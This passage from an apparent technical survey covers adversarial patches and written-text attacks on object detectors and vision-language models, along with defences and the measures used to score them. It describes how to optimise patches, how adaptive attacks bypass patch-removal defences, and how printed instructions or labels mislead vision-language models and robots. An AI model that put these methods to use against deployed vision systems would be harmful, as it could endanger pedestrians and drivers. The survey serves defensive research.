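The attacker may not know how the user will phrase the request. Liang and colleagues kept each patch fixed and tried three other prompts on the 331 photographs.

| Model | Success with the training prompt | Success with three other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 28.0% to 45.9% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 39.2% to 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 17.1% to 17.9% |
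| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 1.3% to 2.3% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 19.7% to 42.7% |

The gated models still failed mainly by omitting the box, while Qwen3-VL-2B never omitted it. The patch for LFM2.5-VL-3B almost stopped working. MiniCPM-V was the most robust of the eleven models with its training prompt but became more vulnerable with every other prompt. Only its training prompt included the instruction to give the coordinates and "nothing else".

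With those prompts, MiniCPM-V also produced no valid box in 7% to 9% of cases. The study counts any badly formatted answer as a missing box, so in some of these cases the model may have found the person but written the position in another form. A patch's success rate against a vision-language model therefore depends on the prompt as well as the patch and the model.

### Digital patches and printed ones

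Liang and colleagues pasted all their patches into image files rather than printing them, and all their attacks were white-box. Printing could weaken these patches considerably. Biton and colleagues found that patches that cut YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55 in image files cut it only to 0.88 when printed.

The training did little to prevent such a loss. It did not vary blur or perspective, and it gave total variation, a measure of the differences between neighbouring pixels, a weight of 0.01. The paper's formula averages these differences, so with pixel values between 0 and 1, total variation cannot exceed 1. A black-and-white chequerboard, the roughest possible pattern, would therefore add 0.01 to the training objective, as much as one percentage point of a detector's confidence. The patches for detectors had fine detail, which a distant camera blurs.

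The study's own patterns were not printed, but 41 of its 331 photographs show people in shirts printed with adversarial patterns that other researchers had made for older detectors. When no further patch was added, each of the eleven models detected at least 95% of these people, so these older patterns, at least, do not transfer to current models.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a printed patch designed to hide an object from a vision-language model that writes bounding boxes as text. Researchers have physically attacked vision-language models, but they measured other outputs. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) shone a torch through coloured plastic and a cut-out triangle to make models mislabel or misdescribe a scene. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested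 a clothing patch that changed how models interpreted infrared video of the wearer but was not meant to hide the wearer. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put written instructions on real objects and misled ten models in question answering, planning and navigation, with success rates of up to 98%.

### False objects made with words

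Liang and colleagues tried only to hide people. The closest precedent for an appearing attack on a model that writes boxes is another experiment by Gao and colleagues. They reversed their loss to raise the probability of a chosen box that covered 4% of the picture, in the top left corner. MiniGPT-v2 put its box there in 61.84% of cases, compared with 0.13% for unaltered pictures. The object in the prompt was always somewhere in the picture, so the attack moved a detection instead of creating one. It also required altering the whole image file.

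Models that connect pictures with language can also read text in a picture, so an attacker can use the simpler method of adding words. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues attacked CloudTrack, which lets a drone search for an object described in words. Grounding DINO first finds all the cars, and a vision-language model then checks whether each one fits the description. The researchers digitally added "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" to a civilian car, and the system reported it as the police car it was looking for. Optimised lettering of this kind succeeded in 92.0% of cases with GPT-4o, now several generations old, and in 92.5% with InternVL2.5. On pictures not used in the optimisation, the rates were 91.0% and 66.5%.

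The choice of words mattered much more than their appearance. Well-chosen words in plain lettering succeeded in about 85% of cases on both models, whereas poorly chosen words with optimised colours and placement succeeded in 0% and 41%. Burbano and colleagues also tested printed signs on a small robot car and measured the driving commands. With a sign telling the car to proceed, GPT-4o output commands to drive towards an obstacle in about 90% of cases, compared with 4% without a sign.

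The police car is a false detection if the standard is what was physically there, but perhaps not if the standard is what a person would see, since people also recognise police cars by their lettering. The researchers did not ask anyone what they saw. A mislabelled household object is a clearer error. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers bearing an object's name, such as "cup", in a simulated home where a robot had to fetch that object. One network drew boxes around things. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, then compared the contents of each box with the object's name. If the similarity exceeded a threshold, CLIP's label replaced the original one.

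The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 runs, and in some of them the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. Iranmanesh and Liu selected these runs from 1,199 because any failure in them could be attributed to the sticker rather than to the robot's ordinary mistakes. The robot stored the false label in its map of the room, so the error persisted after the sticker left the camera's view, much as production cars keep a stop sign in memory. However, the robot's original software did not use CLIP in this way. Iranmanesh and Liu added it because they expected that written words would not affect the original detector.

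## Detectors hardened against patches

Most of the detectors in the experiments so far had no protection against patches. A defender can train the detector on attacks, remove the patch from the image before detection, or build a system in which a patch below a certain size provably cannot hide certain objects. Most research on these defenses deals with attacks that hide objects, and some defenses that make objects harder to hide also make false ones easier to create.

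### Training on attacks

In *adversarial training*, a program attacks the detector while it learns, so that it learns to find objects in altered pictures. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, combine strong changes in small patches with changes to the whole image that are too weak for people to notice. With $\theta$ for the detector's weights, $L_d$ for its ordinary training loss and $y$ for the correct boxes, they solve

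$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta_p,\,\delta_g} L_d\big(f_\theta(x + M \odot \delta_p + \delta_g),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The patch perturbation $\delta_p$ can change a pixel by up to 64 of 255 brightness levels, and the global perturbation $\delta_g$ by up to 4. The mask $M$ determines where the patches go. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program runs the detector on the altered images. One backward pass shows how the loss changes with each weight and with each pixel.
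2. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss and the perturbations to raise it.
3. It picks a random square inside the box of about half the objects, with sides 28% as long as the box's diagonal. It divides each square into 64 parts and keeps the 32 where the gradient is strongest.
4. It adds the strong changes in those parts and the weak ones everywhere, then returns to the first step. It uses each batch of images eight times.

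The attacker and the defender share one backward pass, so training takes about as much computing time as usual. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for a method that uses only the weak changes.

The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision (AP) for people. The attacker optimised each pattern against the hardened detector itself. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are the clothing textures described earlier, applied here to a rendered person. Training included neither.

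| Training | Clean photographs | Thys and colleagues' patch | Clean rendered scenes | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weak changes only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT lowered the detector's score on clean photographs by less than one point. These figures cover only people, and Li and colleagues give no results on clean photographs for the 80 classes they trained the detector on, so the effect on other objects is unclear.

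Training on square patches alone left AP at 35.4% against Thys and colleagues' patch, slightly worse than ordinary training, and below 2% against both clothing textures. Adding weak changes raised AP to 72.8% against the patch, but only to 24.9% and 19.5% against the textures, less than weak changes achieved alone. Most of the gain against clothing came from keeping only the parts of each square with the strongest gradients, possibly because training on whole squares prepares the detector for squares, while scattered fragments look less like any particular attack.

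PBCAT's benefit varied between detectors. On FCOS, a one-stage detector, it raised AP against Thys and colleagues' patch only from 53.9% to 58.0%. On DN-DETR, it raised AP from 2.4% to 56.3% against the patch but only to 16.8% against AdvTexture. PBCAT also starts from an adversarially trained image network. No such network was available for the YOLO family, so Li and colleagues did not test YOLO detectors, which most physical attacks target.

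For a physical test, they ran the hardened Faster R-CNN on four videos of people in adversarial clothes. They report that it found the wearers in most frames but give no rates. They argue that digital tests are enough because printing weakens an attack. This assumes that printing and filming do not also weaken the defence, but they did weaken one of the patch-removal methods below.

### Training in rounds

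An attacker can respond to a hardened detector by optimising a new patch against it, and the defender can then train on that patch too. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, repeated this cycle five times with YOLOv10. They optimised either one or three patches per round, and trained the next detector either on the latest patches alone or on all patches so far. They tested each detector on patches absent from its training data, and subtracted the effect of a plain grey patch.

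In the simplest set-up, which used one new patch per round and none from earlier rounds, hardening barely changed AP on clean images, which stayed at 0.58 to 0.59. (This AP averages over stricter overlap requirements than usual, so the values are lower than those above.) A grey patch reduced AP to 0.52, and adversarial patches lowered it by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at worst. Every hardened detector resisted first-round patches better than the original did, but patches from later rounds did more damage on average than those from the first.

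Using three patches per round revealed that detectors trained only on the latest patches partly lost what their predecessors had learned. Each new detector was worse than its predecessor at resisting the previous round's patches. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set fixed this. Later detectors then tended to do better on average across all patches, but the patches also tended to get stronger, and new ones still lowered AP below the grey-patch level. The gains per round were too irregular for Bayer and colleagues to predict whether either side would eventually win.

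The rounds could also help an attacker against other detectors. When the training set included all earlier patches, later patches tended to work better on 21 unhardened YOLO detectors. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. Their evidence is strongest for training on finished patches, and no detector was trained on more than 15 of them. Their experiment did not test PBCAT's approach of computing new perturbations throughout training.

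### Finding and removing the patch

Other defences leave the detector unchanged. They search the picture for a patch, blur it or paint over it, and pass the result to the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine such defences on 11 detectors, using 94 patches from 13 attack methods. The table gives the AP for people under hiding attacks, both averaged over the tests and in the worst case.

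| Defence | How it looks for the patch | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – |
| NutNet | Generative model of ordinary images | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | General segmentation model | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | Detector trained to find patches | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Sharp differences between pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Adyolo | Detector trained to find patches | 63.1% | 26.6% |
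| SAC | Segmentation network trained on patches | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually high entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Zmask | Unusually strong internal activations | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.2% | 12.0% |

The top three defenses perform almost equally well on average, but NutNet has the best worst-case result and takes 71 milliseconds per image. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for use in a car.

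The defences improved AP least against patches that look like natural pictures, such as a picture of a dog. The benchmark paper's explanation is that these patches differ statistically from the others, so a defence trained on ordinary patches overlooks them. But natural-looking patches also did much less harm. Without a defence, AP was 73.5% and 71.2% under two natural-looking attacks, compared with 33.9% under Thys and colleagues' older patch. NutNet removed the natural-looking patches less often, but AP with NutNet was still higher under those attacks (80.5% and 81.3%) than under the older patch (72.3%).

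All these patches were optimised against the detector alone. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker includes the defence in the optimisation. The researchers found that adaptive attacks substantially weakened several defences. For instance, an attacker can bypass LGS by making the patch smoother, which removes the sharp differences that LGS detects. PAD held up well, and they attribute this to its complex segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. This protection is limited, because a patch that defeats PAD may exist even if gradient descent did not find it. Jedi and Zmask were also fairly robust because they detect properties that a patch needs to work.

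Li and colleagues ran their own adaptive attacks on five of these defences. The next table compares the two studies on Faster R-CNN.

| Defence | Mean AP under patches that ignore the defence | AP under Thys and colleagues' method, adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 37.3% |
| NAPGuard | 85.8% | 47.0% |
| LGS | 80.6% | 24.1% |
| Adyolo | 72.8% | 39.0% |
| Jedi | 68.1% | 64.4% |
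| SAC | 65.8% | 57.1% |

The columns come from different test sets, so the sizes of the drops are only approximate. But the ranking changes almost completely, with Jedi and SAC moving from the bottom to the top. LGS did worse than no defence. The studies disagree about SAC, which the benchmark's researchers found easy to bypass, so the outcome also depends on the quality of the adaptive attack. Against the clothing textures, none of the five kept an AP above 5%.

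The researchers also ran the defences on 540 frames of their printed patches, taken at different distances, angles and light levels. Defences that did well in the digital tests generally did well here too, except PAD. It still found and removed the patches, but it often mistook the people for patches and removed them as well, so the detector missed them. PAD's masks had tended to include large areas of background in the digital tests, which was an early sign of this problem.

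### What a guarantee covers

A defence that survives today's adaptive attacks may fail against a better one. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits, whatever its pixels, can hide a particular object. *DetectorGuard*, which Xiang and Mittal describe as the first such system for patches that hide objects, runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that marks where objects seem to be. If the second network marks an object where the detector reports no box, the system raises an alert.

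The second network evaluates small windows of 33 by 33 pixels, spaced 8 pixels apart, and combines the results. A patch 32 pixels wide can therefore affect at most $(32 + 33 - 1)/8 = 8$ windows in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 in an image of 416 by 416 pixels. To certify an object, a program tries every position of the patch and sets all the evidence from the affected windows to zero, which is the worst an attacker can do. If enough evidence remains for every position, any patch of that size leads to either a detection or an alert.

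*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for alerts. The program draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the whole image into two parts, and the program runs an ordinary detector on each of the 120 parts. If the patch is reasonably small, some parts contain none of it, so the attacker cannot influence the boxes found there. The program discards a box found in a part if more than 60% of the box's area lies inside a box of the same class from the full image, merges the remaining duplicates, and reports the rest.

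An attacker could exploit the discarding step by planting a misplaced box that causes the program to drop a good one. The proof allows for this. With $b_m$ for a box found in a patch-free half, $b^*$ for the object's true box and $|\cdot|$ for area, the final output always includes a box that covers more than this share of the object:

$$\frac{0.6\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b^*|}{|b^*|}$$

Suppose the true box has an area of 100 and $b_m$ has an area of 50, of which 10 lies outside the object. The planted box must cover more than 30 units of $b_m$. At most 10 of those units can lie outside the object, so more than 20 lie on it, and the guaranteed coverage is over 20%. The main results require only that the guaranteed coverage exceed zero, so a box that covers a small part of the object counts.

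The table gives the share of all objects that each system can certify against one square patch covering 1% of the image. Xiang and colleagues tested both systems with the same detector on VOC and COCO, two standard sets of photographs. They set the detection threshold so that, with no attack present, the detector found 80% of objects on VOC and 60% on COCO.

| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
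|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 61.9% | 13.7% | 44.6% |
| Close to it | 25.1% | 49.8% | 8.0% | 31.8% |
| On it | 12.0% | 21.5% | 3.0% | 18.1% |

The last row matters most because printed cards, clothes and stop-sign stickers all go on the object itself. Even ObjectSeeker leaves about four fifths of objects without a guarantee in that case. The size limit also excludes many attacks. If a person fills half the height of a square image, a card 40 centimetres wide already covers about 1.3% of it, and adversarial clothes cover far more. Eykholt and colleagues' pair of stickers counts as two patches. In a test on 200 images, ObjectSeeker certified only 5.1% of objects with a patch on them against two patches of 0.5% each.

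Both systems lower AP on clean images by around one point. DetectorGuard also raises false alerts, on 5.2% of VOC images in this comparison and on 1.7% of driving images in Xiang and Mittal's own tests with YOLOv4. At 20 frames a second, the lower rate averages one false alert every three seconds, although the errors would probably cluster in similar frames. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could hand control to the driver after an alert, which would be impractical at that rate. ObjectSeeker's drawback is its computing time, though it can process an image in 40 milliseconds with eight graphics cards and some shortcuts.

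Certified systems do worse than the best patch-removal methods against attacks that aren't designed to evade the defence. Under one such attack in the 2025 benchmark, YOLOv3 had an AP of 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. NutNet's figure could fall if an attacker adapts to the defence. ObjectSeeker's certified share, however, is a minimum that holds against every patch within the limits.

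Some recent progress on certificates has been in classifiers. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extend guaranteed attack alerts to images the classifier mislabels even without a patch. *CertMask* (2025) describes a set of masks that provably covers every possible patch position, with computation that grows only linearly. These advances might carry over to detectors, since Xiang and Mittal built DetectorGuard from a robust classifier and expected it to improve as classifiers did.

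### When resisting one attack helps the other

The easiest way to protect against hiding is to lower the detection threshold. Suppose a patch has reduced a pedestrian's score to 0.20, and a sticker elsewhere has raised the score of a false stop sign to 0.15. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector reports neither. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 makes it report the pedestrian, but also the false stop sign.

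Adding a backup detector makes hiding attacks harder but appearing attacks easier if the system accepts a box from either detector. If a pattern fools each detector half the time, independently, a hiding attack succeeds 25% of the time and an appearing attack 75%. Requiring both detectors to agree swaps the two figures.

ObjectSeeker applies the more permissive rule to 121 images, the original and its 120 half-images. It reports a box found in even one half-image, unless that box duplicates one from the full image. This makes real objects difficult to hide, but it also means that a false sign needs to trigger a detection in only one view. Even without an attack, when Xiang and colleagues lowered the threshold for boxes from half-images, they could certify more objects, but more of the reported boxes were wrong.

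Adversarial training carries a similar risk. Bayer and colleagues warn that if too many people in the training images wear patches, the detector may learn that a patch is part of a person and report people who aren't there. They therefore put patches on only a quarter of the people, and in testing they also pasted patches at random places in the image. PBCAT might help against attacks that create false objects, because it trains on perturbations that raise a loss which also penalises false boxes, but its main tests used attacks that hide people.

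Xiang and Mittal sketch an extension of DetectorGuard to defend against false objects, but report no results for it. A robust classifier would check each reported box and delete those it classifies as background. They accept that this may fail when the patch fills most of the false box, arguing that a patch has no correct label. Zhao and colleagues' poster fills the box in this way, and the detector reports it as a stop sign. If a car brakes for the poster, the attack has succeeded even if the poster has no correct label.

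### Checking whether an object fits the scene

A context check can address both attacks if it examines the places where the detector reports nothing as well as its detections. A filter such as GhostBusters, which only rejects reported signs, cannot recover a hidden one. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020; a different team from PBCAT's) introduced SCEME, a check designed to address both attacks. It uses the regions proposed by the first stage of Faster R-CNN, including those that the second stage labels as background.

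SCEME uses a network that combines each region's features with information from the other regions and the whole scene. The region's features and a record of how much of that information the network used form a *context profile*. For each class, and for background, the researchers trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the profiles of ordinary examples. If the detector labels a region "stop sign", SCEME passes its profile to the stop-sign autoencoder and flags the region if the reconstruction is poor. When an attack hides a person, the detector labels the person's region as background, so the background autoencoder should reconstruct its profile poorly. When an attack creates a false object, the detector gives a background region that object's label, and the object's autoencoder should also reconstruct the profile poorly.

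The table shows how well the check separated attacked regions from clean ones on COCO. The score is the probability that the check rates a random attacked region as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. FeatureSqueeze is an older check that simplifies the image and looks for changes in the detector's output.

| Attack | FeatureSqueeze | SCEME, region's own features | SCEME, with context |
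|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, stickers | 0.687 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Appearing, stickers | 0.540 | 0.971 | 0.989 |
| Hiding, faint digital noise | 0.682 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Appearing, faint digital noise | 0.578 | 0.810 | 0.886 |

SCEME worked against both types of attack, but most of the result came from the region's own features rather than the explicit context, perhaps because those features already include some information from the surroundings. The researchers also used digital stickers, although they restricted them to printable colours and smooth patterns.

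SCEME's check works only if the first stage of Faster R-CNN proposes the hidden object as a region. The researchers assumed that nobody attacks this stage, because they knew of no such attacks. But Wu and colleagues' clothing patterns and Huang and colleagues' car camouflage, both from 2019, lower the first stage's objectness scores. SCEME cannot check for a hidden person if such an attack removes every region around them.

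SCEME catches more attacks at settings that also produce more false alarms. In a separate test on 1,000 stop signs altered so that a detector would mislabel them, it caught 54% while wrongly flagging 0.1% of clean regions, and 74% while wrongly flagging 1%. With 100 regions per image, the 1% rate averages one false alarm per image.

SCEME detected appearing attacks best when the false object overlapped a real one, because the two labels then conflict. A false sign alone at the roadside is harder to detect, especially a stop sign at a junction, where a real one would be plausible.

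Like DetectorGuard, SCEME does not specify what a car should do after an alert. If the car brakes, an attacker can stop it just by triggering an alert. If the car ignores the alert and relies on the detector's original output, it will still miss a pedestrian hidden by an attack.

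## How the loss functions and success measures compare

Published success rates for these attacks are hard to compare because researchers optimised different losses and counted success in different ways. The loss affects how strong the resulting pattern is. The success measure can matter even more, because two measures can rank the same two patterns in opposite orders.

### How each loss divides its effort

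Suppose four candidate boxes overlap one person, with confidences of 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.02. Assume the detector computes each confidence $s$ from a raw output $z$ by the sigmoid function $s = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The slope of the loss with respect to $z$ then determines how strongly the optimiser pushes down each box's confidence. The table shows each box's share of the total slope.

| Loss to minimise | Example | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
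|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest $s$ | Thys and colleagues' patch | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of $s$ | Lu, Sibai and Fabry's stop sign | 18% | 47% | 31% | 4% |
| Sum of $-\log(1-s)$ | Tu and colleagues' rooftop object, which also weights by IoU | 52% | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| Sum of $\max\{z+1, 0\}^2$ | Wu and colleagues' clothing | 69% | 31% | 0% | 0% |

A loss that uses the maximum score across boxes matches the condition for hiding an object, but only the highest-scoring box receives a gradient at each step. Still, a change that lowers its score often lowers the scores of overlapping boxes, which depend on many of the same pixels.

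The average has a smaller slope for the box at 0.90 than for the one at 0.20, which a threshold of 0.25 would already discard. The 0.90 box's share of the total slope shrinks further as the number of low-scoring boxes grows. A thousand background boxes at 0.02 have a combined slope of 19.6 before averaging, compared with 0.09 for the box at 0.90. Lu, Sibai and Fabry limited this problem by averaging only over stop-sign boxes. A plain sum, such as the one in *SLAP*, gives the boxes the same relative slopes as an average.

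A loss that sums scores above a cut-off acts on every box above it and ignores background boxes, however many there are. But the attacker has to guess the detector's confidence threshold. Moving Wu and colleagues' cut-off from −1 to −3 would lower the equivalent confidence from 0.27 to 0.05, which is below most thresholds in use.

Another solution is to select the relevant boxes before computing the loss. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) hide people from infrared cameras with a sheet of heat-blocking material, which looks cold to the camera. They optimise the sheet's outline instead of its colours. Their loss sums $-\log(1-s)$ over the person's boxes before non-maximum suppression (NMS), so background boxes cannot dilute it.

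*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes LGP, an attack that targets the same number of boxes for every object. Otherwise, the optimiser would work mostly on objects with many candidate boxes, and the attack might fail on objects with few. For each object, LGP selects the five boxes with the best overlap and the five with the highest scores. As the image changes, LGP keeps searching for the boxes that best match this original selection, because a slightly different box can replace one that it has suppressed.

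LGP makes faint changes to a whole image file instead of adding a patch. On Faster R-CNN, it started with an average of 34 boxes per image and reduced average precision (AP) from 51.0% to 1.5%. Two versions of a standard attack that used 2,000 boxes reduced AP to 3.4% and 2.4%. So a small, well-chosen set of boxes can be enough, although LGP also differs from those attacks in its loss and in how it limits the changes.

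### Why a confident detector can stall the optimiser

A sigmoid flattens out near 0 and 1. The slopes of the score and of its logarithmic version are

$$\frac{ds}{dz} = s(1-s), \qquad \frac{d}{dz}\big[-\log(1-s)\big] = s$$

At a score of 0.99, the slope of the score is about 0.01, so an attacker who minimises it by plain gradient descent makes almost no progress at first. The logarithmic loss has a slope of 0.99 at the same point, which makes the gradient 100 times as large.

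An appearing attack has the same problem when the score is near 0. On a bare wall, the score for a stop sign might be 0.01, where the slope of $s$ is again about 0.01 but the slope of $\log s$ is $1 - s$, or 0.99. Kotuliak and colleagues' logo attack uses the logarithm, while Zhao and colleagues' appearing loss uses the objectness itself. Zhao and colleagues' poster still worked, probably because each step used only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moved by the same amount however small the slope. Adam, the optimiser that Yong and colleagues use, also compensates for a small gradient by dividing each step by the gradient's recent size.

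Neither remedy corrects the balance between photographs. Suppose one person in a batch has a score of 0.99 and another has 0.50. If the loss is the score, their slopes are 0.01 and 0.25, so the optimiser works mostly on the second person, even though the first is harder to hide. With the logarithm, the slopes are 0.99 and 0.50. The total variation penalty can also outweigh a small slope, in which case the optimiser smooths the pattern instead of strengthening the attack.

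Multiplying objectness by class probability creates a similar imbalance. If the objectness is 0.99 and the class probability is 0.90, the slope of the product is 0.009 for the raw objectness output and 0.089 for the raw class output. A small change to the class output therefore changes the product about ten times as much as the same change to the objectness output. This may help explain why one of the patches Thys and colleagues trained to minimise the product came to look like a teddy bear.

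The logarithm also has a disadvantage. If the patch is too small in a photograph to hide the person, that person's slope stays near 1 throughout training, which diverts the optimization from people whom a slightly better pattern could hide. The plain score has its steepest slope at 0.5, closer to the usual detection threshold.

LGP includes a third option for detectors with a background class. The usual cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_b$, where $p_b$ is the background probability. Its slope with respect to the raw background output, $z_b$, has size $1 - p_b$, so it is large while the box is still classified as an object and shrinks as the box becomes background. The alternative, a logit loss, is $-z_b$. Its slope always has size 1, so a small slope can't stall the optimization, but the slope is also just as large for a box that is already 99% background.

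### Including the box's position

The losses above use only scores. The loss for the P3A patch, from *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, multiplies the confidence by the box's intersection over union (IoU) with the person. The researchers first tried minimising the IoU alone, which failed on every image. The IoU fell only to about 0.6 and the confidence stayed high, so the detector still reported the person.

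They also offer a theoretical argument for the combined loss. They bound its Rademacher complexity, a quantity that limits how much worse a pattern can do on new photographs than on the training ones:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}} \le \frac{(\alpha_{\text{obj}} + \alpha_{\text{cls}} + \alpha_{\text{IoU}})\,B}{\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log K}{n}}$$

Each $\alpha$ is the fastest rate at which one factor of the loss can change with the image, $B$ is the largest change the patch makes to an image, $n$ is the number of training photographs, and $K$ is the number of boxes considered. Including the IoU adds $\alpha_{\text{IoU}}$, which weakens the guarantee, so the bound is no reason to include it. The bound also applies to new photographs, whereas the researchers cite it as support for transfer to new detectors.

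### One set of scores, four success rates

Suppose a camera films an attacked object in five frames, and the detector's highest confidence for it in each is 0.08, 0.22, 0.28, 0.45 and 0.72. The next table counts the frames in which the attack succeeds, first for an attacker trying to hide a real object, then for one trying to make the detector report a false object with the same scores.

| Detection threshold | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
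|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A low threshold therefore makes it harder for a hiding attack to count as a success and easier for an appearing attack. Eykholt and colleagues used both a low threshold, 0.1, and a high one, 0.8.

Yong and colleagues found that the success of earlier infrared attacks depended heavily on a high confidence threshold. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.4 could cut the success rate from over 90% to below 20%. More than 70% of the people in such a test must therefore have had scores between 0.4 and 0.7, so the patches had lowered the detector's confidence scores without really hiding them. Yong and colleagues recommend plotting success against the whole range of thresholds. Their own physical patch succeeded in over 88% of cases at distances beyond 25 metres with a threshold of 0.5.

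The digital tests used about 120 pedestrians whom the detector had found with the highest confidence. This keeps the detector's ordinary misses from counting as successful attacks, but it also excludes the faint and partly hidden people whom a detector often has to find in real camera footage.

Liang and colleagues varied the threshold for all six detectors in their comparison with vision-language models. The success rates are conditional, counting only images in which the model still detects the person behind a grey patch.

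| Detector | Thresholds | Success rate at each |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 | 67.2%, 73.1%, 78.3%, 83.8% |
| YOLO26s | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 | 40.7%, 56.7%, 65.3%, 67.9% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 | 34.7%, 49.8%, 61.9%, 68.6% |
| YOLO-World | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 11.1%, 16.8%, 18.2%, 23.1% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 4.5%, 29.3%, 63.6%, 81.2% |
| Grounding DINO Base | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 3.6%, 22.5%, 54.9%, 77.4% |

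Whether Grounding DINO or YOLO-World is more robust to the patches depends on the threshold, so a comparison is incomplete without one. At 0.1, both versions of Grounding DINO were more robust than YOLO-World, but at 0.2 both were more vulnerable. At 0.4, the attack on Grounding DINO Tiny succeeded 18 times as often as at 0.1.

The low thresholds can also let through more false boxes, which this test does not penalize. Every photograph contains one person, and the model passes if any of its boxes fits that person well enough. The same threshold can also be stricter for one detector than for another, since Grounding DINO's scores come from comparing image regions with words. A fairer comparison would set each threshold so that the detectors produce the same number of false alarms on clean images.

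The researchers' definition implies that they apply the threshold to the grey-patch test as well, but they do not say whether they did. If so, the set of counted images also changes with the threshold, and the success rate for hiding could fall as the threshold rises, which cannot happen with a fixed set. Suppose a model finds 100 people behind the grey patch at a low threshold, and the adversarial patch hides 40 of them. At a higher threshold, the model might already miss 35 of those 40 behind the grey patch, leaving 65 people to count. If the adversarial patch hides the other 5 and 10 more people, the rate falls from 40% to 15 out of 65, or 23%.

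### What average precision leaves out

AP does not depend on any one threshold, because it uses only the order of the scores, not how high they are.

Suppose a detector produces four boxes for a set of photographs with three people in them. In order of confidence, the boxes score 0.90 (correct), 0.80 (correct), 0.60 (false) and 0.50 (correct). Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first person, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so AP is 92%. Now suppose an attack divides every score by five. The scores become 0.18, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.10, and a detector with a threshold of 0.25 reports nothing. The order has not changed, so AP is still 92%. (Evaluation software often discards boxes below some very low score, so AP would eventually fall if the scores kept shrinking.)

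A real patch lowers the scores of the people wearing it but not those of false boxes elsewhere, so it usually changes the order. AP falls because some people now rank below false boxes. The size of the drop depends on how many false boxes the detector produces on the test photographs, which has nothing to do with the patch. With no false boxes, a patch could lower every person's score from 0.90 to 0.05 and leave AP at 100%.

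*ARMOR* (2026), which describes a defence for aerial car detectors, uses separate measures for the patch and the detector. It uses the average confidence over all real cars to measure whether a patch works, and AP to measure how well the detector separates cars from everything else. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* similarly reports how far a patch lowers the objectness relative to its original value. For printed patches, it uses a ratio of scores instead of a per-image reduction, because a drone can hardly film the same car from exactly the same position with and without a patch.

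These measures do not depend on a threshold either, but they do not show whether the detector reports the object. The five frames above have an average confidence of 0.35, and a detector with a threshold of 0.25 misses the object in two of them. If the confidence were 0.35 in every frame, the average would be the same, but the detector would never miss the object. A ratio can also mislead, because lowering a score from 0.90 to 0.45 is a larger relative reduction than lowering it from 0.30 to 0.20, but only the second hides the object at a threshold of 0.25.

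### Misplaced boxes and the P3A measure

AP can also exaggerate an attack's effect when a pattern splits the box around a person into several smaller ones, as happened with Wu and colleagues' sweatshirts. The P3A researchers point out that the usual success rate, one minus recall at an IoU of 0.5, has a similar fault. If none of the smaller boxes overlaps the true box enough, the person counts as hidden, even though a car using the detector would still brake.

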